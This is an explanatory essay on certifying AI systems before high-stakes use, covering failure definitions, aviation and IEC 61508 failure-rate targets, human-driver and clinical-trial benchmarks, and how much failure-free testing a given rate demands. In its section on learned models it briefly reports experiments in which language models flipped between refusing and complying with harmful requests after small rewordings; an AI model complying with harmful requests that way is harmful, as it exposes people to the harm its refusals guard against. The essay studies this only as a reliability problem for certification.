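# Certifying AI systems before high-stakes use, and what it costs to demonstrate reliability

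## What certification before deployment requires

Certification is an authorised body's formal decision to permit the use of a system for a stated purpose under stated conditions. Governments have long required it for aircraft and medicines, because a failure can kill and because passengers and patients cannot check the product themselves. Some now want similar requirements for AI systems. In September 2026 Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. A year earlier Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, had asked governments for mandatory testing and certification of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. Certification is difficult because a regulator may require a failure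 rate so low that no affordable amount of testing could demonstrate it.

Certification requirements differ a good deal between fields. In aviation, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines a hypothetical airborne neural network that helps to keep an aircraft on the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and wings photograph the runway, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot steers accordingly. The study assigns the system to the strictest of aviation's assurance levels, which covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

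A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver within a defined service area. It can injure its passengers and also cyclists who never agreed to ride in it. An AI that issues prescriptions takes a patient's history and orders a drug without a doctor checking the order first. When it errs, the harm may appear weeks later and look like the illness.

### What a certificate contains

A usable certificate specifies the system, its exact version, its use, its operating conditions and the failure rate the certifying body will tolerate. For a robotaxi, it might cover one vehicle model running one numbered software release, carrying passengers without a driver on the streets of one district, below a given speed and not in snow, with at most a stated number of injury crashes per million miles. Without the version and conditions, the approval would also cover software that nobody has examined and weather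 in which nobody has tested the car.

Existing law requires most of this. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an aircraft's type certificate, which approves its design, includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations the design meets and any further conditions. *Annex VII* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires a certificate to name the provider, identify the system and give any conditions on its validity. *Article 3* of the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" to include the context and conditions of use.

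AI rules tend not to specify a tolerated failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reviewed the EU, US and Chinese approaches and found no major framework that puts acceptable risk into numbers. They propose that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs before engineers measure the system against them. Choosing the number is a value judgment, unlike measuring the system against it. A test result has a definite meaning only when the number is public and fixed in advance. Anyone can then repeat the test to confirm or refute the certificate. However, their measuring tool covers less than this scheme needs. It estimates how often small random changes to sampled inputs produce a wrong answer, which can differ widely from how often the system fails on the inputs it meets in service.

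### Benchmarks, company audits and release decisions

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test items that a model gets right. People sometimes treat it as a certificate, although it comes with no operating conditions and usually counts all errors alike. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting slip from the deletion of a user's files, or an agent that fails on a known group of tasks from one that fails at random. An operator could keep the first kind of agent away from those tasks, but the second kind has no such tasks to avoid. Benchmark items are also rarely a fair sample of what the system will face, so even a perfect score gives no failure rate for a particular use.

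An audit of a company examines how the firm works, including its quality controls, records and handling of complaints. Under the EU's AI Act, this is separate from assessing a product. A notified body, an organisation (often private) that an EU state has designated to assess products, examines the provider's quality management system and, separately, the AI system's technical documentation. Good process is indirect evidence of reliability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes how careful development gives assessors confidence that faults are rare, from which they infer that failures will be rare too. That second step needs its own argument, since a well-run company can still train a bad model.

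Certification takes the decision to release a system away from its developer and gives it to a body that can refuse. The developer knows the system best, but it also earns money from the release and can change its own threshold. The distinction is weaker in practice because, as Levy and Perl note from the legal literature, providers under the AI Act largely certify themselves. Outside approval also does not relieve the developer of responsibility. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the designer and maintainer of an AI system stay accountable for it unless the law assigns that duty elsewhere. The agency advises against describing AI in human terms partly because such language obscures who is responsible for a malfunction.

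### Failure, failure rate and operating conditions

A failure is an event that occurs in use, while a fault is a defect in the product. Certifiers care about harmful failures, and counting them requires a definition of harm. The definition must specify, for example, whether a robotaxi fails when another driver runs into it, and whether a prescribing AI fails when it orders a drug that harms the patient but that a careful doctor would also have ordered. Different definitions give different counts from the same record. The definition should also include severity, as in the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

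The failure rate is the probability of a defined harmful failure per hour, per mile or per use. Aviation's target of 10<sup>-9</sup> catastrophic failures per flight hour, for example, specifies a severity and a unit as well as a number. The unit should match how the system operates. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, contrasts a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong and so needs a probability of failure on demand, with flight control, which runs continuously and needs a rate per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that even for flight control a rate per flight may be more sensible, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

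Suppose the runway network fails once in a million landings, or 10<sup>-6</sup> per landing. That is 10<sup>-6</sup> per flight hour on one-hour flights and 10<sup>-7</sup> on ten-hour flights. The network looks ten times safer on the longer flights only because it does nothing during the extra nine hours. For the robotaxi, the rate per hour is the rate per mile multiplied by the average speed, so 10<sup>-6</sup> per mile at 20 miles per hour is 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour.

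| Example | One possible definition of harmful failure | Natural unit | Some operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne neural network | A position error large enough to steer the aircraft off the runway | Per landing | Runway types, light, rain, camera condition |
| Robotaxi | A crash that injures someone and that the car could have avoided | Per mile | Streets, speeds, weather, time of day |
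| Prescribing AI | An order that a competent doctor would reject as dangerous for that patient | Per prescription | Drugs, diagnoses, patient ages, completeness of records |

Operating conditions are the places, weather, users and inputs for which a system is approved. Vehicle engineers call them the operational design domain. A system's failure rate depends on its environment. Littlewood and Strigini remark that the same computer operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. A robotaxi company could lower its failure rate per mile by choosing easier streets, without changing its software. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) therefore treats the domain as a boundary and holds that a developer can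 argue for safety only within it. It also proposes a way to derive that boundary from data, so that the same description can be used to warn operators when the system nears the edge.

Some engineers have resisted assigning probabilities to software failures, since a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone repairs it. Littlewood answers that the uncertainty comes from the inputs, because nobody knows when the next one that triggers the fault will arrive. AI agents built on language models add another source of randomness, because they can give different results on the same input.

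### The reliability a system has and the reliability it has demonstrated

Every system has a true failure rate in its operating conditions, which nobody knows exactly. Its demonstrated reliability is the failure rate that the evidence supports at a stated confidence level. Suppose two companies run identical driving software in the same city, one for ten thousand miles and the other for ten million, and neither car crashes. The software has the same true failure rate in both cases, but the second company has demonstrated a much lower one.

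Littlewood separates making a system acceptably safe from demonstrating that it is, and treats both as engineering tasks. In hardware manufacturing, the demonstration has a standard form, which *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes. Engineers test a number of items, record the failures, and accept the product if the result meets a threshold chosen beforehand. The chance of rejecting a good product is called the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk.

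The stated confidence limits the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a system that is worse than the required bound. In the classical sense, 95% confidence means that such a system would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, a claim that requires an assessor to state a prior belief. Some such statement of doubt is unavoidable because assessors can rarely assert a reliability claim with certainty, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

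A certifying body can judge a system only by what the applicant has demonstrated, so it may reject one that is safe. Better engineering alone will not solve this problem. Improving the software may even weaken the applicant's case, because the existing evidence is about the previous version.

### Why learned models strain the usual methods

Approval of conventional airborne software depends largely on traceability. Engineers write down what the system must do, derive more detailed requirements, write code to meet them and test the code against each one. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this documentation and verification the foundation of aviation software certification.

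The FAA describes an AI implementation as "learned, rather than designed". A neural network may consist of thousands of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a designer cannot trace them to any higher-level requirement. No one wrote the network's behaviour as code, so a reviewer cannot check it line by line. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) adds that a formal design specification for a learned model is generally not feasible, and that developers commonly specify the training data and its coverage instead. An assessor can inspect that specification, but it does not settle what the model must do on inputs that fall between the examples.

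Small changes of input can also alter the output. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests after minor changes of wording, and they conclude that approval based on benchmarks could pass unsafe systems. Rabanser and colleagues include robustness to such changes in their definition of reliability, since an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but mishandles "end my plan" is of little use to real customers. The prescribing AI could face the same problem if a patient used a brand name where the test cases used the generic one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that digital systems in general jump from one output to another in ways that simple mathematics cannot capture. In conventional code, an engineer can usually find the branch where the behaviour changes and test both sides of it, but a trained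 network has no such branch to find.

Developers also cannot list every possible input. To specify the runway network fully, they would have to describe every way a runway can look, in any light and with any pattern of rubber marks, puddles and worn paint. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) identifies the difficulty as describing the operating conditions thoroughly enough and then showing that the collected data represent them. According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, complete testing of the operating conditions is infeasible for images and video, while simple models that read a few sensor values avoid much of this problem. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a working group on aircraft, cars and railways, lists seven challenges for certification, including specifiability, robustness and the representativeness of data,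 and looks for techniques and applications that avoid some of them.

Frequent updates add to the burden of certification. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again, which limits how often a developer can update it. Nobody can assess every version of a system that learns in service, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the agency still regards as a research problem.

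Littlewood argues that a bad repair can increase unreliability without limit, so the conservative course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only its failure-free operation since the repair. US aviation rules do allow for minor changes, meaning those with no appreciable effect on reliability or other characteristics relevant to airworthiness. A developer who retrains a network will find it hard to show that the change is minor, because retraining can change all the weights at once.

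Much of the existing approach to certification still applies to AI systems. The code and chips that run a trained model are conventional engineering. The FAA also expects its general rules, which require that equipment perform its intended function and that any failures have acceptable effects, to work for learned systems. But it considers its detailed guidance on how to show compliance for software and complex hardware inadequate for these systems.

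### The steps of the job

1. The certifying body and the applicant define the use, the operating conditions and the harmful failures, and the certifying body sets the highest failure rate it will tolerate for each severity.
2. Assessors calculate how much testing would demonstrate that rate at the chosen confidence.
3. The applicant looks for earlier evidence and simulation results that can justify a shorter test.
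4. Engineers add redundant components or a runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the AI and switches to a safe fallback, and estimate how often the parts would fail together.
5. Where the model is small enough, they prove mathematically that its output meets a stated property for every input in a stated region.
6. The parties weigh the cost of more evidence, including the benefits that delay withholds, against the harm it might prevent.
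7. The applicant submits the evidence, often within a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its use), and the authorised body grants, restricts or refuses the certificate.
8. The operator begins with a small or supervised release and widens it as experience in service adds to the evidence.

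## Setting the failure rate the system must meet

A certifying body can choose a tolerable failure rate in two ways. It can start from the harm a failure would do and allow worse harms less often, as aviation regulators do. Or it can start from how well people do the task today and require the system to match or beat them, which is more common for vehicles and medical tests. The first method gives a number even for a task nobody has performed before. The second requires data on current practice, but it shows whether people would be safer with the system than without it.

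### Aviation's severity classes

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on an aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives each class a verbal term and an average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Effect | Verbal term | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
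| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Probable | 10<sup>-3</sup> |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10<sup>-9</sup> |

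Each step up in severity cuts the tolerated failure rate by a factor of a hundred. The limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and for the two most severe classes the agency may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit shown.

The guidance also prevents longer flights from lowering the runway network's calculated failure rate per hour. For failures that matter only in one phase of flight, the FAA has applicants calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the flight's length. If a wrong position estimate could be catastrophic, the network's limit is therefore 10<sup>-9</sup> per landing.

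### Where 10<sup>-9</sup> comes from

The figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s and the general British rules that followed. According to the FAA's history, they reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems, so severe accidents from that source should stay below 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour.
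3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
4. Dividing 10<sup>-7</sup> equally among 100 conditions gives 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour for each.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation trade press, starts from a different accident rate. It puts accidents in the 1970s at about four per million hours, with systems causing about four per ten million, and treats 10<sup>-7</sup> as a deliberate improvement on that. Both accounts reach the same target, but in this one it requires a fourfold improvement in safety rather than roughly preserving the existing level.

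So the limit for a single condition depends on an accident record, a rough share and an assumed count, all round numbers. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, or 6 × 10<sup>7</sup> hours in all, a single catastrophic condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring. This fits the FAA's description of something nobody expects to see in the life of an aircraft type. A hundred such conditions would produce about six accidents. An aircraft type with 300 would produce about 18 and still meet the limit for each condition. The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and it credits the good record in service to using them together with fail-safe design.

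The main requirement of fail-safe design is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions. If one wrong output from the runway network could by itself take the aircraft off the runway, the design would be unacceptable even at a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup>.

The 10<sup>-9</sup> figure also applies to software less than people often suppose. It covers what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" contributors, most clearly worn or broken components. For mistakes in requirements, design or code, the agency accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, and it lets applicants rely on disciplined development that becomes stricter as severity rises. A neural network's misreading of an unusual runway is closer to a design mistake than to a worn part, so an authority that required a network to demonstrate 10<sup>-9</sup>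 by itself would be asking for more than the FAA asks of conventional software under this guidance.

### Bands for continuous and on-demand use

Outside aviation, engineers often use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels. Each level has one band of failure rates for systems that act on demand, no more than about once a year, and another for systems that act often or continuously.

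| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

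The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has about that many hours (8,760). A shutdown system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in a hundred leaves the plant unprotected once a century, or about 10<sup>-6</sup> times per hour. These two failure rates, one per demand and one per hour, mark the boundary between levels 1 and 2 in their respective columns.

Confusing the per-demand and per-hour columns leads to large errors. Littlewood gives the requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as 10<sup>-3</sup> failures per demand, which is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A continuously operating system that failed 10<sup>-3</sup> times per hour would fail a hundred times too often to meet level 1. He also mentions a figure of 10<sup>-12</sup> per hour for some railway applications, which is a thousand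 times lower than the lowest rate in level 4, or one failure in over 100 million years of running.

### The human driver as a benchmark

For road vehicles, the most obvious comparison is with human drivers. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, puts American traffic deaths at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per mile. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour. The British regulators' budget for all severe accidents from aircraft systems was 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour, so a car that matched human drivers would fall some way short of aviation's standard, even allowing for one figure counting deaths and the other accidents.

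The benchmark also varies with time and place. The US rate was 1.19 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it was 1.02 nationally but 0.62 in Minnesota, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026). A robotaxi in Minnesota with a rate of 0.8 would beat the national average but do worse than the state average. A fair target has to come from roads, weather and traffic like those the system will operate in.

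British law sets a higher safety standard for automated vehicles than the average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. It notes that the average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk.

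American figures give a rough idea of the difference between an average driver and a careful one. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that of 39,254 deaths in 2024, 11,904 involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 11,288 involved speeding. Without the alcohol-related deaths, the 2024 death rate would fall from 1.19 to about 0.83 per 100 million miles. Without either group, it would lie between 0.49 and 0.83, depending on how many deaths belong to both. This estimate is crude, since some of those crashes would have happened anyway and the miles those drivers covered should also be subtracted. Still, it suggests that a careful driver might be 30% to 60% safer than average, which would greatly change what a developer has to demonstrate.

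The British government declined to include a numerical target in its draft principles for automated vehicles. It argued that a target would require more data than small early deployments can supply, though it cites Waymo's low US crash rates as a sign that automated vehicles can beat the average driver. It also noted that risk varies between types of road, that some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and that crash statistics arrive only after the authorisation decision. The draft therefore has ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Examiners can observe this behaviour before deployment, but they can't use the principles to calculate how much testing is needed. The government's case also depends on its belief that a vehicle that behaves like a careful driver will have a careful driver's crash rate, but a machine may make mistakes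 that no careful driver would.

techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) supports the choice of behaviours over numbers, as one might expect from a trade body whose members would have to meet the target. Parliament must still approve the final text.

### Non-inferiority trials in medicine

In medicine, researchers can formally compare a new practice with an existing one in a non-inferiority trial. They assign people at random to one or the other and decide in advance on a margin, the largest worsening they will accept. The new practice passes if the confidence interval for the comparison excludes any worsening larger than the margin.

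Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, applied this to breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022 they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The margin was 20%.

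There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because 1.18 is below the 1.20 margin, the AI-supported method was non-inferior. The trial did not show it was better, because the interval includes 1 (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute reduction as 0.21 per 1,000, with an interval from a rise of 0.28 to a fall of 0.70. Even a trial of this size could not rule out a rate 18% higher than under present practice.

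Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, favoured AI more clearly, at 80.5% against 73.8%, a significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers are still the better basis for a safety target because they are cancers that screening failed to catch in time. Sensitivity can rise because screening finds slow-growing cancers that would never have made anyone ill.

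The margin is itself a tolerated failure rate. Twenty percent of 1.76 is about 0.35 per 1,000, so the researchers were prepared to accept roughly one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Such a margin needs a justification, for instance that AI reduces radiologists' workload. Margins can also accumulate. If three successive systems were each compared with the one before and passed while being 20% worse, the last would miss 73% more cancers than the original practice (1.2<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.73). Regulators can prevent this by always comparing new systems with the original practice. The result applies to radiologists and AI working together, so it doesn't set a failure rate for the software alone.

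### A public rate and a shared budget

Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the tolerated failure rate and the input range before anyone tests the system, which is compatible with either way of choosing the rate. They compare the choice to a speed limit, which reflects society's acceptance of some accidents in exchange for mobility. They also add a way to turn the total rate into requirements that engineers can test one by one.

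Levy and Perl illustrate this with the camera network of an automatic emergency brake. The total tolerated rate, δ, is a budget that the authority and the developer divide among failure modes:

P<sub>total</sub> ≈ Σ ω<sub>i</sub> · P(failure | ε<sub>i</sub>) ≤ δ

Here ε<sub>i</sub> is a type of disturbance, such as glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise in the sensor. P(failure | ε<sub>i</sub>) is how often the system fails while that disturbance is present, and ω<sub>i</sub> is its exposure weight, or how much of the time it is present. A rare disturbance can have a higher failure rate than a common one and use up the same share of the budget.

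They give no numerical weights, so this budget is invented. Suppose an authority tolerates 10<sup>-7</sup> harmful failures per hour from a robotaxi's pedestrian detector and reserves a tenth of that rate for causes nobody has listed.

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Share of the budget, per hour of driving | Highest failure rate while the condition lasts, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
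| Glare | 2% | 4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Reserve | n/a | 1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | n/a |

Each figure in the last column is the budget share divided by the share of hours. For glare, 4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> divided by 0.02 gives 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. If the operator moved the same car to a city where low sun causes glare for 6% of driving hours, glare alone would contribute 1.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> and exceed the whole budget, with no change to the software. The exposure weights therefore belong in the certificate's operating conditions, and someone has to check them in service.

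Adding the failure rates of individual problems can also mislead. A camera that works despite either glare or a scratched lens might fail when both occur, so the failure budget needs separate entries for such combinations.

The total failure rate in Levy and Perl's example is less convincing than the method. They adopt aviation's 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour for a car, but that figure came from estimating the share of accidents caused by system failures and counting the failure conditions in aircraft, and nobody has done either for cars. The figure is about 300 times lower than the rate of deaths per hour of human driving. An emergency brake also acts only when a collision threatens, so a probability of failure per demand would describe it better.

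### Objections to these targets

Any overall rate can hide who is harmed. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 16 car occupants and 4 cyclists a year, and that robotaxis would kill 4 occupants and 8 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 12, but deaths among cyclists, who gain nothing from the robotaxi rides, would double. Similarly, Potter notes that US cyclist deaths rose 4% in 2025 while the overall death rate fell.

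The British draft principles address this by stating that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, a law firm's account of its response, want vulnerable road users expressly recognised as a group. They also consider the draft's wording that vehicles should "be considerate" around such people too weak. Levy and Perl place fairness outside their certificate, though an authority could add a ceiling for each group to their budget. Showing that a system meets each ceiling would be difficult, because each group supplies only part of the data. The mammography researchers reported results by breast density, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives sensitivity among women with extremely dense breasts as 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Even with AI, screening missed more of these women's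 cancers than average.

A second objection is that the public may reject a machine that is only slightly safer than a person. Several respondents to an earlier British call for evidence argued this, according to the Department for Transport's summary, noting that people hold rail and aviation to stricter standards than drivers and calling the average driver an unambitious benchmark. Most of the 80 responses came from organisations, so they are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The government also commissioned six public workshops, where participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard and supported it more once they understood that it was above average. Separate research by DG Cities, a British consultancy, found that an even higher standard could raise public support significantly.

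The government replies that nobody has defined that higher standard, and that insisting on it would delay vehicles that could already save lives. A certifying body can weigh the harm from delay against the value of further evidence. But those lives would also be lost if the public rejected the vehicles, so the body has reason to consider how its choice would affect public acceptance, even if it thinks the public's standard is inconsistent.

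A failure rate is hardest to set for an AI use with no accident record. Levy and Perl give emergency response and acute clinical triage as examples of work that has depended on human instinct, where society has never agreed on a failure rate and has no history from which to derive one. They call for public deliberation to reach that agreement. But where people already do the work, researchers can create the missing record. In the Swedish trial, they did this by using the control group to measure how often ordinary screening missed cancers among comparable women. For the prescribing AI, independent doctors could review a sample of human and AI prescriptions without knowing which was which, and apply the same definition of a dangerous order to both.

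That option isn't available when no human does the task. An authority would then have to start from severity. Like the British regulators, it would need a total amount of harm that people will accept and a guess at how many ways the system can cause it. The regulators took their total from decades of flying. For a new kind of AI system, the authority would have to choose the total itself and revise it once the first failures showed whether the guess was right.

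## Calculating how much testing that rate requires

Once an authority has chosen a tolerable failure rate, assessors can calculate how much testing would demonstrate it. The simplest plan is a failure-free test, which a system passes only if it completes a set number of tests without failure. Any plan that allows failures needs more tests to reach the same confidence, so the failure-free test gives the minimum number of tests for a claim that rests on testing alone.

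### The failure-free test

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability p, and that the result of one test has no bearing on the next. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An assessor who wants confidence C that the true rate is below p must make the test so long that a system with a rate of p would pass it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

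n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and C = 95%, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the system needs 299 tests. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, n ≈ 4.6/p. For a system that runs continuously, p is the failure rate per hour and n is the number of hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples to engineers who work with the IEC 61508 standard.

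| Tolerated failure rate, per test or per hour | Failure-free tests or hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests or hours, 99% confidence | Time for 95% if each test takes an hour | Time for 95% if each test takes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 299 | 459 | 12 days | 5 minutes |
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 months | 50 minutes |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 3.4 years | 8 hours |
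| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>5</sup> | 34 years | 3.5 days |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 340 years | 35 days |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 3,400 years | 11 months |
| 10<sup>-8</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 34,000 years | 9.5 years |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 340,000 years | 95 years |

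The times assume one copy of the system running continuously. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires ten times as much testing, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half. Testing can feasibly demonstrate a rate of 10<sup>-4</sup> per demand when engineers can trigger the system at will. At 99% confidence, this requires 46,000 demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test on that scale for Sizewell B's protection software, but only after the power station had its licence.

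### Testing at aviation's rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate the reliability of flight-critical software by the usual method, life testing. In life testing, engineers run several units under operating conditions and record when each one fails. The paper's target is a failure probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10<sup>10</sup> hours, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour.

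If a system exactly meets that target, the expected time until r failures among n units is 10<sup>10</sup> × r/n hours. One unit would therefore be expected to run for 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. The expected wait for a first failure would be 114,000 years with ten units and 114 years with 10,000. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper demonstration would take longer. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant computers would rarely allow more than ten units. They also argued that running several separately written versions of a program would not solve the problem, because nobody could demonstrate that the versions fail independently.

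Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in the same year with Bayesian statistics, which treat the unknown failure rate as something about which an observer holds beliefs and revises them. They considered an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches a program run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will survive another t hours is

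t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of running 10<sup>9</sup> hours, the observer must first see 10<sup>9</sup> failure-free hours. For a ten-hour flight, the same expression gives a failure probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> only after about 10<sup>10</sup> failure-free hours, which is Butler and Finelli's figure. Littlewood and Strigini note that classical and Bayesian methods generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer has strong grounds for confidence before the test begins. In their example, an observer who wants an even chance of 10<sup>6</sup> failure-free hours but will test for only 10<sup>3</sup> must already believe, before testing, that the program has that chance.

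Showing with 95% confidence that the runway network has a failure rate of at most 10<sup>-9</sup> per landing requires 3 billion landings without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each landing five times a day, would take about 1,600 years to complete them.

### Extrapolating from repaired faults

Developers test software, repair the faults they find and test it again, so they usually have a record of a falling failure rate. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this record and extends it to predict the rate after the latest repair. Developers might hope to use this prediction instead of running the long test needed to observe that rate directly.

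Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the points fairly well. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so it needs a failure probability of 2.8 × 10<sup>-15</sup> per input. According to the fitted line, the developers would reach this after removing 23 faults. But they can't repair a fault until it has caused a failure, and the 23rd would cause one about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, which would take 340,000 years at normal speed. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also assume that the fitted line holds for more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the data.

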